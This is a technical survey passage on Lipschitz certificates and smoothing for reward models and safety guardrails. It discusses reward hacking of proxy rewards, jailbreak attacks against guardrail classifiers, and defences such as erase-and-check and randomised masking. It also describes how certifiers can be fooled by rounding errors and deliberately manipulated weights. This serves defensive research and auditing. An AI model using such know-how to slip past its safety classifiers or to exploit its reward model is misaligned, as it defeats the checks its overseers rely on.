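The theory assumes a distance between responses under which the true reward changes gradually. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example in a language model's internal representation, but do not construct such a measure. The assumption may fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. A later section discusses whether it holds for safety judgements. The proof also does not cover the language models in the experiments, because they choose discrete words instead of drawing points from a Gaussian.

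Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method does not deal with regions where the proxy reward is flat but wrong. Suppose a reward model adds a small bonus for every extra sentence, because people in its training data tended to choose longer responses. The error then grows gradually over thousands of responses, with no sharp peak. A gradient penalty might even draw the policy towards such a region, and anyone relying on the small gradient would wrongly conclude that nothing was amiss. They did not observe this in their experiments.

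### Constraining the reward model itself

The more direct remedy is to limit how fast the reward model's score can change with its input. No published language reward model appears to have been trained to meet a stated Lipschitz bound, though theoretical work often assumes one. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) justifies the assumption by noting that real inputs and parameters stay within a bounded region, where standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant. But a finite bound can still be far too large to be useful, as the GloRo experiments showed for ordinary training.

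The closest practical method trains the reward model to give similar scores to an input and its paraphrase. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 28 changes that should not affect which of two responses is better, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. The table shows how often the better response got the higher score.

| Test category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, changed |
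|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy in every category, and it helped with kinds of changes not seen in training. In the safety category, though, the drop shrank only because accuracy on the original inputs was lower. The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard one on both the original and the changed safety inputs, so the smaller drop does not justify using it in a component that blocks dangerous outputs. In the downstream tests, language models aligned with the paraphrase-trained reward model gave the better response in up to 59% of comparisons.

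Like a gradient penalty, this method acts only on sampled inputs and gives no bound. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) applies the same idea to models that score a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Averaging the scores for several paraphrases of the instruction made the rewards more consistent but required several queries per reward. Penalising variation in scores across paraphrases during training improved both consistency and accuracy, with no extra queries afterwards.

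Other methods apply different kinds of smoothing. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalises jumps in the score from one token of a response to the next, which does not directly limit the difference between two similar responses. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) subtracts a reference score and passes the result through a sigmoid. A response that deserves a score 2 points above the reference then gets a reward of 0.88, and one wrongly scored 10 points above it gets almost 1. The false peak therefore gives only slightly more reward, but it is still there and just as narrow.

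*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) constrains a learned reward directly with a spectral-norm penalty, but only in a small grid world. The penalty produced a simpler reward than ordinary training, which had overfitted to the experts' exact paths. But it also smoothed away the rise in reward from left to right, which reflected the experts' one shared aim of moving right towards the goal.

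## Safety classifiers for text

Companies that deploy language models often add a guardrail classifier, a second model that scores each prompt or response for harm and blocks those that score above a threshold. The certified-radius formula would suit this task, but it needs a Lipschitz constant and a distance between inputs. Most guardrail classifiers are transformers, whose attention layers have no global Lipschitz constant. Text is also discrete, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distance between two prompts.

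### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector. An attention layer mixes information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for each token is the weighted average of all the values.

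In a linear layer the weights stay fixed after training. In an attention layer they depend on the input, through a product of two terms that both change with it. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, show what follows when each of the $N$ tokens is a single number. If $a$ is the product of the query and key weights, the output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} \propto e^{a x_i x_j}.$$

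When $x_i = 0$, all the scores are zero and the output is the plain average of the tokens. The slope of the output with respect to $x_i$ at that point is

$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x) + \tfrac{1}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the tokens. The variance has no upper limit, so neither does the slope. For example, take $a = 1$ and the tokens 0, $c$ and $-c$. The slope is 1 when $c = 1$, 67 when $c = 10$ and 6,667 when $c = 100$. In the last case, moving the first token from 0 to 0.05 shifts nearly all the weight to the token at 100, and the output jumps from 0 to 99.

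A real language model has a finite vocabulary, so its token vectors have bounded length. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs, but Kim and colleagues point out that the constant depends on the input range. It also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), so the bound for a 10,000-token prompt is ten times the bound for a 100-token one. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use to keep the vectors at a standard size, can also amplify changes in its input. It divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries, and a common setting allows slopes of up to about 316 when the entries are nearly equal.

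### Transformers with an enforced bound

One remedy is to change how attention computes its scores. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. This gives a global Lipschitz constant if queries and keys share a weight matrix, although the bound still grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens. *LipsFormer* (2023), which describes an image transformer, states that sharing the matrix lowers performance, and uses the cosine of the angle between query and key instead. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) builds attention layers that are 1-Lipschitz on a bounded set of inputs if each layer's step size is small enough for that set.

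Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited every weight matrix throughout training. They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the vector length $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, which makes attention 1-Lipschitz for inputs of standard size. To keep the residual blocks from doubling distances, they made each of the $N$ blocks output $(N-1)/N$ of its input plus $1/N$ of the correction it computes.

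Their largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of web text. The table shows how often the prediction was right.

| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |
| None (ordinary model) | – | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |

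To match the ordinary model, the Lipschitz-constrained model needed four times as much text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which would turn any realistic margin into a certified radius of practically zero. The true constant is probably far smaller, because the bound assumes the worst case in every layer. Over 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Newhouse and colleagues leave tighter bounds to future work.

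Classifying text is easier than predicting the next token, so a guardrail classifier might lose less accuracy under a Lipschitz bound of 10. Newhouse and colleagues did not test this, but their 2-million-parameter transformer reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

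Even with a small Lipschitz bound, the way distance is measured would limit what a certificate could usefully cover. Newhouse and colleagues measure the change to an input by the largest change in any one token's vector, so replacing one token counts as much as replacing all of them with equally distant ones. If a certificate covered replacing a single token with any other in the vocabulary, it would cover every text of the same length, and the classifier would have to give them all the same answer. A useful certificate under this measure can therefore cover only swaps between tokens with similar vectors.

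### Certificates in edit distance

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) gives a method for computing a Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance for small convolutional classifiers. These classifiers turn each character into a vector, apply a convolution to overlapping windows of text, add up the results and compute class scores.

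The constant is a product of three factors:

1. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character vector. The first factor is the length of the longest such vector or the largest distance between any two, whichever is greater.
2. Each character appears in several windows and meets a different matrix in each. The second factor is the sum of these matrices' norms.
3. The third factor is the size of the difference between the last layer's weights for the two classes.

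The product of the layers' Lipschitz factors bounds the classifier's Lipschitz constant. Dividing the margin by this bound and rounding down gives the number of text edits that cannot change the decision. With a margin of 2.7 and a bound of 1, the certificate covers up to two edits. During training, each layer is divided by its factor to keep the constant at or below 1.

The table shows results for networks with one convolutional layer. The exact figures come from trying every possible single edit.

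| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film review sentences) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake-News | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

On AG-News, the certificate took about 0.01 seconds per text, while trying every edit took 29 seconds. However, the bound is loose. The classifier withstood every possible single edit on 62.1% of the texts, but the certificate covered only 38.8%. The constraint also lowers accuracy. On SST-2, the same architecture reached 86 to 89% without it, and always guessing the more common class scores 55.7%. The Fake-News results are much better but come from only 50 texts. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because a single character matters less in them.

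Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles to extending the method to transformers. Attention is not Lipschitz, transformers perform poorly when they read single characters, and the tokeniser, which groups characters into tokens, has no known Lipschitz constant. Changing one letter can alter several tokens at once.

### Deleting and masking parts of a prompt

Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it treats the classifier as a black box. For text, a program can delete random tokens instead of adding noise, run the classifier on many shortened copies, and return the most common label.

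If the program deletes each token with a probability of 90%, a token that an attacker has replaced disappears from 90% of the copies, which then match copies of the original text. Each class's share of the vote can change by at most 10 percentage points, so a 70–30 majority survives. Deletions also produce matching copies after an attacker inserts or removes tokens, so the certificate can cover those edits too.

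*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) applied this to RoBERTa, a mid-sized transformer, and deleted a larger share of tokens from longer texts. On tasks such as spam detection, varying the deletion rate raised the average certified radius by more than 50% over a fixed rate, with little loss of accuracy. The paper also reports that the number of texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 50,000, that corresponds to about five more edits, because each additional replacement multiplies the number of possible texts by several million. Each certificate requires 4,000 runs of the classifier, so, as with images, smoothing suits audits better than live screening.

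In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) hid random tokens of the user's prompt from an 8-billion-parameter language model but kept the fixed template around the prompt. They trained the model to judge these incomplete prompts. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

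The certificates in that paper are much weaker than reported. At 70% retention, a single replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, enough to outvote the rest. If $\rho$ is the share of copies without any replaced token, the paper's proof requires the winning answer to lead by more than $2(1-\rho)$. With one replacement, $\rho$ is 0.3 and the required lead is 1.4. A lead cannot exceed 1, so the proof certifies no replacements at all. The theorem as printed requires a lead of only $1 - 2\rho$, or 0.4, and the paper reports an average radius of about 15 tokens. A valid certificate requires much heavier masking. With 10% of the tokens visible, the proof can cover at most six replacements in a 100-token prompt, but the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions is 34%, compared with 68% when 90% are visible.

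The SmoothLLM defence randomly changes characters in a prompt and takes a majority vote over the language model's responses. Its original guarantee relied on the assumption that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured two kinds of attack on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that success rates decline gradually as more characters change. In one case, their fitted curve falls below 5% after six changed characters and levels off at about 1.3%.

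A weaker assumption is that an attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes, and the number of votes needed can be calculated from this. This is more realistic, but $\varepsilon$ comes from tests of known attacks. A new attack may tolerate changes better, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) gives the simplest proof, which uses neither noise nor smoothness. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on a prompt and on versions with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erasing 0 to 20 tokens from the end produces 21 versions, one of which is the original harmful prompt. Erase-and-check therefore catches at least as large a share of harmful prompts with added text as the filter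 alone catches without it. The drawback is that harmless prompts get more chances to trigger a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, the combined rate could be as high as 21%.

| Method | Changes covered | What the guarantee depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | One or two character edits | A Lipschitz bound for a small convolutional network |
| Huang and colleagues | A limited number of inserted, deleted or replaced tokens | A large majority among randomly shortened copies |
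| Cheng and colleagues | Replaced tokens in the user's text | The same, and only with heavy masking |
| Kumarappan and Mehrotra | Text added to a harmful request | Measured success rates of known attacks |
| Erase-and-check | Added text up to a set length | The filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts |

None of these certificates covers free rewording of a prompt, which can change most of the characters while keeping the meaning. Huang and colleagues therefore call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for the attacks that matter.

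### Verifying only the last layer

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to define harmful inputs by meaning instead of spelling. They trained three guardrail classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and analysed only the final step of each. This step takes the single vector $x$ into which the transformer has condensed the prompt and computes the score $\sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

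They collected the vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with its sides aligned to the main directions in which the vectors vary. Finding the lowest score in a box is easy. If coordinate $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$, the lowest value before applying $\sigma$ is

$$\sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i) + b.$$

If the resulting score is above the threshold, the classifier flags every vector in the box. No box passed this test for any of the three classifiers. Dividing the vectors into clusters with a separate box for each did not help, and neither did lowering the threshold.

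Some of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues used to draw their boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.07, well below every threshold. A box that contains the vector of such a text must fail, so their conclusion that all three classifiers have "safety holes" was almost inevitable. The low scores are real errors, but running the classifier on the texts is enough to find them.

A box can also fail even when the classifier flags every text in it. Suppose four harmful prompts have the vectors $(-2, 0)$, $(2, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the score is $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 + 2.5)$. All four score at least 0.62, but the box around them has a corner at $(-2, -1)$ that scores 0.38, and there may be no prompt with that vector.

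The corners of a box are much farther from its centre in high dimensions. The standard BERT uses vectors of 768 numbers. If the numbers in a vector of that size are uncorrelated and equally weighted, and the box extends three standard deviations each way, the score at the worst corner is 83 standard deviations below the average. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn such a point back into text.

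The boxes also miss many harmful prompts. For Llama, a box drawn around 9,900 toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones. The number of dimensions explains much of this, though Kezins and colleagues attribute it to how the larger model spreads out its representations of harm. In any given coordinate, a new vector has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the 9,900 earlier ones. Llama's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, so if these were independent, only about 44% of new vectors would land inside the box.

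### What the coverage figures mean

Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the harmful vectors. The final layer turns each distribution into a Gaussian distribution of scores before $\sigma$ is applied, so a standard formula gives the share of scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced missed harm against false alarms, this share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

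Lowering the thresholds raised coverage to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, but it also raised the number of false alarms among 100 harmless test texts from 25 to 83 for GPT-2 and from 6 to 59 for BERT. Llama's threshold was already the lowest considered.

The percentages describe the fitted curves and can differ considerably from the classifiers' performance on actual texts. BERT flagged 86 of 100 harmful test texts at the threshold where its coverage was 55%. Llama flagged all 100 with a coverage of 80%, and GPT-2, the least accurate of the three classifiers, had the highest coverage. BERT's 100% is also a rounded value from a fitted curve, since some of the toxic texts used to fit that curve scored below even the lower threshold. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts the classifier flags would be more direct and require no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

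Both analyses start after the encoder, so they do not limit how far a small change to the prompt can move the vector.

### The evidence for deployed guardrails

According to Kezins and colleagues, the safety claims for current guardrails rest entirely on red-teaming, in which people and automated programs try to get harmful requests past the classifier. They include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in this assessment, a system they consider the state of the art and one that has held up well in such tests.

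Red-teaming tests the whole system on real prompts, including rewordings that no current certificate covers. The results apply only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate of similar attempts is probably below 0.1%, but this bound does not apply to new methods of attack.

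## Checking that the guarantee holds for the deployed program

The certified-radius formula is proved for real numbers, but a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. The usual 32-bit format for neural networks holds about seven significant digits. It cannot represent 16,777,217, so a program that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 gets 0. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

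A certificate can therefore be false even though the theorem behind it is true. This can happen in three ways:

1. The program that computes the Lipschitz constant returns a value that is too small, because of its method or a bug.
2. The certifier rounds its own calculations in a direction that makes the radius too large.
3. The network rounds when it runs, so its scores differ from the ones the theorem describes.

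### Flaws in the GloRo certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three flaws in the released code for GloRo, a method that adds a "not certified" class to a classifier.

One flaw was in the power iteration that estimates each layer's norm from below. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small constant to each vector's length before dividing by it. When a layer's weights are tiny, this constant is no longer negligible and the estimate comes out too low. The error was about 6% for a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, and it can be far larger.

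Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with no robustness training and changed its weights without meaningfully changing its true Lipschitz constant. The GloRo code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, out of 10,000 test images in total, so the true robust accuracy at that radius was at most about 13%.

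The code also mishandled ties. It should have left only the winning class out of the list of rivals, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. In the road-camera example, if "pedestrian" also scored 3.0, the code would ignore it and could certify "clear road", although the smallest change might flip the decision. If all the scores are equal, no rivals remain and the code certifies any radius. Tobler and colleagues found inputs that triggered this on all three image networks they tested.

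The last flaw was rounding. For extremely small weights, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, which also certifies any radius.

These flaws matter most when someone chooses the weights or inputs to exploit them. On three normally trained networks, GloRo's certified robust accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points higher than that of a certifier with a correctness proof. This small difference gives little reason to distrust the published GloRo results, although the three networks were simpler than the convolutional networks that produced the best of those results.

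### A certifier with a correctness proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what the code must do and an automatic prover checks that it always does it. They proved that if the certifier approves an output at radius $\varepsilon$, every input within $\varepsilon$ of the original gets the same class. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the inequality behind Gram iteration.

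The certifier computes norms by Gram iteration, which approaches them from above, and it stores numbers as exact fractions. Their numerators and denominators would soon become enormous, so it cuts each fraction to 16 decimal places at each step and adds the largest possible error back to the bound. This took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Checking each output then took about 8 milliseconds.

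At a radius of 0.3, the certifier certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images. The share of images on which attacks failed was only 1.72 percentage points higher, so the bound was tight for the network tested. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

A certifier can avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding can invalidate the guarantee. They searched just inside computed radii for inputs that changed the decision, and succeeded in up to 15% of attempts on an MNIST network when they also measured the distances with ordinary rounding. They succeeded less often, but still sometimes, when they measured distances more strictly.

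Rounding error depends on the number of inputs and operations, so subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius is not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues could still break some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that must contain the true value. To two decimal places, for example, 2/3 becomes the range from 0.66 to 0.67. The certifier computes a range for the radius in the same way and uses its lower end.

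### Rounding when the network runs

Neither remedy covers the network's own rounding. The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes its scores exactly, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge.

A network that rounds has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose a program should return its input but rounds it to two decimal places. The inputs 0.00499 and 0.00501 give 0 and 0.01, a slope of 500, and the slope grows without limit as the inputs approach 0.005 from either side. Increasing $L$ therefore cannot make the certificate valid.

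Jia and Rinard (2020) had already shown, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding can make other kinds of verifier produce false robustness claims. Lipschitz bounds usually overestimate how fast the scores change, so this slack might absorb the rounding error. Murray tested whether it does on the three image networks from the Dafny study.

False certificates existed for all three networks, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The largest is about 2,000 times smaller than a change of one grey level in one pixel. When the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009, the largest exceeding a change of two grey levels in one pixel. A separate search at the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, found no false certificate for any test image.

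The results were worse when an attacker controlled the weights. Murray altered the three networks so that rounding errors became large while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The certifier with the correctness proof still approved 9,549 MNIST images at the standard radius, and a search refuted 24 of those certificates. It refuted 2.5% of the certificates on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The search may have missed some false certificates, so the true shares could be higher. The alteration lowered the MNIST network's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion.

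### Adding rounding to the certificate

Murray's remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and bounds the rounding separately. Let $M$ be the gap between the winning score and a rival's, as the running network computes it, and let $K$ bound how fast the exact gap can change. The certificate holds if, for every rival,

$$M - K\varepsilon - (E_0 + E_\varepsilon) > 0.$$

Here $E_0$ is the most that rounding can change the gap at the original input, and $E_\varepsilon$ is the most it can change the gap at any input within $\varepsilon$ of it. The exact gap at the original input is at least $M - E_0$. Moving the input by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the exact gap by at most $K\varepsilon$, and rounding at the new input can lower the computed gap by a further $E_\varepsilon$.

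In the road-camera example with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, "clear road" leads "vehicle" by 1.5 and $K\varepsilon$ is 1.2. The certificate against "vehicle" still holds if the two rounding terms add up to less than 0.3.

To bound these terms, the certifier tracks the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the existing error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds new error proportional to the size of the signal. The certifier also checks that no value can overflow the number format. It computes the norms by Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with a proven allowance for rounding. For the CIFAR-10 network this takes seconds, compared with many hours using exact fractions.

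The table shows the effect on certified robust accuracy for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. HIGGS is a particle-physics task with 28 measured quantities, and EMNIST consists of handwritten characters. In the last column, extra measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network replace some worst-case estimates.

| Data | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding covered | Covered, with measurements |
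|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

Checking an input took 2 to 8 milliseconds on a laptop, or 5 to 16 with the measurements.

CIFAR-10 loses the most because rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 200 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST task. The two networks have the same hidden layers, so network size does not explain the difference.

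Accounting for rounding also reverses the earlier comparison on CIFAR-10, where the verifier DeepPoly had higher certified robust accuracy than the Lipschitz method. With most of the 32-bit rounding included, DeepPoly's certified robust accuracy falls from 41.3% to 3.0%.

In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding error removed no certificates on any of these networks. A small critic can often run in 64 bits, which makes this the simplest option for a robot's safety filter. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. The worst-case error in a sum of 3,072 products, as in the first layer for CIFAR-10, is then 150% of the combined size of its terms, compared with about 0.02% in 32 bits.

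Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and it approved no images at the standard radii on the networks with adversarial weights. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it.

The theory allows for any order of addition, but not for every shortcut in hardware and software. For example, TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit numbers with zero. Slightly larger error terms account for this, but the analysis does not cover specialised processors. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct bound on the exact network may not hold for the deployed one. In their tests, deliberately manipulated networks misled every verifier.

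### Low-precision training of large models

Large Lipschitz networks raise the same problem on a bigger scale. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. (LiResNet occasionally overflowed in this format on ImageNet, so they trained it in 32 bits.)

Storing an orthogonal matrix in bfloat16 can raise its Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. The matrix in the Cayley example had entries of size 0.6 and 0.8, which bfloat16 rounds to about 0.6016 and 0.8008. The rounded matrix stretches every vector by 0.16%. The largest LipNeXt model has 32 blocks, each of which applies two matrices. If each of the 64 matrices stretched its input by this much, the model's Lipschitz constant would be about 1.1 and the certified radii about 10% too large. Real errors would partly cancel, but a certificate needs a bound on them.

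Hu and colleagues do not bound the error that remains after LipNeXt's once-per-epoch correction, or the effect of rounding when the network runs. Brau and colleagues therefore warn that whether LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Training can be imprecise as long as an auditor computes the Lipschitz bound afterwards, by running Gram iteration on the final stored weights, and divides the margins by the resulting constant instead of by 1. Rounding at run time is harder to account for. The billion-parameter LipNeXt has layers 4,096 channels wide, and Murray's error bound is useless for sums that long in pure bfloat16. Many processors add 16-bit products in 32 bits, which is much more accurate, but Murray leaves the analysis of that method to future work.

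### A checklist for auditors

1. Where does the bound come from? The auditor should recompute every layer's norm from above, using the weights that will actually run. If the developer compresses or rounds the weights after certification, the old bound no longer applies. It is also worth giving the certifier a set of tied scores, for which the only correct radius is zero.
2. Which arithmetic does it assume? The report should name the number format, software and hardware for both the certifier and the network. For a normally trained 32-bit image classifier, Murray's searches suggest that ignoring rounding is a small risk at standard radii. The same certificate says much less about a 16-bit version.
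3. Does it cover the preprocessing? The HIGGS radius of 0.1, for example, is in standard deviations, so the auditor has to convert it back into each quantity's own units. If the certificate starts after an encoder, the auditor also needs a bound for the encoder.
4. Who supplied the weights? Anyone can post a network online with high accuracy and a false robustness claim. For weights from an untrusted source, the auditor should ignore the claimed radius and use a certifier that covers the network's rounding. If that certifier approves almost nothing, the network should not go into a safety component on the strength of its test accuracy.

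## Deciding whether a safety function needs to be smooth

A Lipschitz bound forces nearby inputs to have similar scores. This helps if nearby inputs are about equally dangerous, but it does harm if they are not. An auditor can therefore confirm every step of a Lipschitz certificate and still find that the component should not have been smooth.

### The case for smoothness

A Lipschitz bound guarantees that untested inputs within a test's certified radius get the same decision as the tested input, but not that the decision is right. Enough tests can cover the whole region of interest when the input is a robot state with a few variables, but camera images have too many dimensions for this. Grid proofs for barrier functions fail with many state variables for the same reason.

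A Lipschitz bound also stops small amounts of noise from changing the decision in clear cases. Random noise rarely does this anyway, so the bound helps most where an attacker may choose the disturbance, or where even a rare wrong decision would cause serious harm.

Smoothness matters more when an optimiser maximises the score, because a smooth score has fewer narrow false peaks for the optimiser to find. Smoothing does not remove broad errors, such as a bias towards long answers.

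### When danger changes abruptly

"Give 10 mg" and "give 100 mg" differ by one character, but the second dose may be lethal. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) describes a test set of such cases for models that read images and text. In one pair, both versions show a railing at a cliff edge, but the user asks about standing "behind" the railing in one and "beyond" it in the other. Other pairs keep the question and change a small part of the picture, such as a traffic light that turns red or a crack in a helmet. *SafetyPairs* (2025) used image-editing models to produce more than 1,500 pairs of pictures that differ only in the feature that makes one of them unsafe.

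Suppose two inputs a distance $d$ apart need opposite answers, and both scores should clear the threshold by $m$. The score must then change by $2m$ over the distance $d$, so the Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least $2m/d$. With $m = 0.2$ and $d = 0.05$, that is 8. Similarly, two instructions with different doses can be one edit apart but need opposite answers. A certificate that covers one edit to the first instruction guarantees the same answer for the second, so one of the answers must be wrong.

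Such pairs also break the assumption of Ackermann and colleagues that the true reward changes gradually with the response. The assumption might hold if distance were based on meaning, because "behind" and "beyond" would then be far apart. But Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that a perfect distance of this kind is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every input would be closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class, so we could store one labelled example per class and give every other input the label of its nearest example.

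A certificate can be useful even with an imperfect distance measure, as long as inputs with opposite labels are further apart than the certified radius. A learned embedding may achieve this for many inputs, but the certificate will be misleading wherever the embedding fails to separate "behind" from "beyond".

### Models that ignore real changes

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a certified model can be too insensitive to changes in its input. They altered handwritten digits from MNIST just enough that people would read a different digit, then checked whether the models' predictions changed. A program made 100 of these images by finding the closest training image of another digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moving the original towards it. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results.

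When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the images altered automatically and 88% of those altered by hand. Tramèr and colleagues gave the same images to a model with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at that radius. On the automatically altered images, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, which is consistent with its certificate, but its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the images altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it rested on the false assumption that changes of this size never alter the digit.

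Robust training made this problem worse. Some automatically generated images, with changes limited to 0.3, changed people's answers. On those images, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist changes of that size never agreed with them.

The radius in these experiments was very large. A change of 0.4 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 11.2, seven times the largest MNIST radius discussed earlier. A change within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 is unlikely to alter what a person sees. Still, the experiments weaken the earlier argument that image classes are far apart. That argument used distances between images in a dataset, and images that people would label differently can lie much closer together than those in the dataset.

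In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) later found signs of the same problem in colour photographs. The standard CIFAR-10 attack can change each colour value by up to 8 grey levels, and they estimated from a small study with human raters that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. A model that scored 100% on this benchmark would have to ignore changes that people can see. The length of these changes can be 12 times the radius of 36/255, so the finding does not show that certificates at that smaller radius are wrong.

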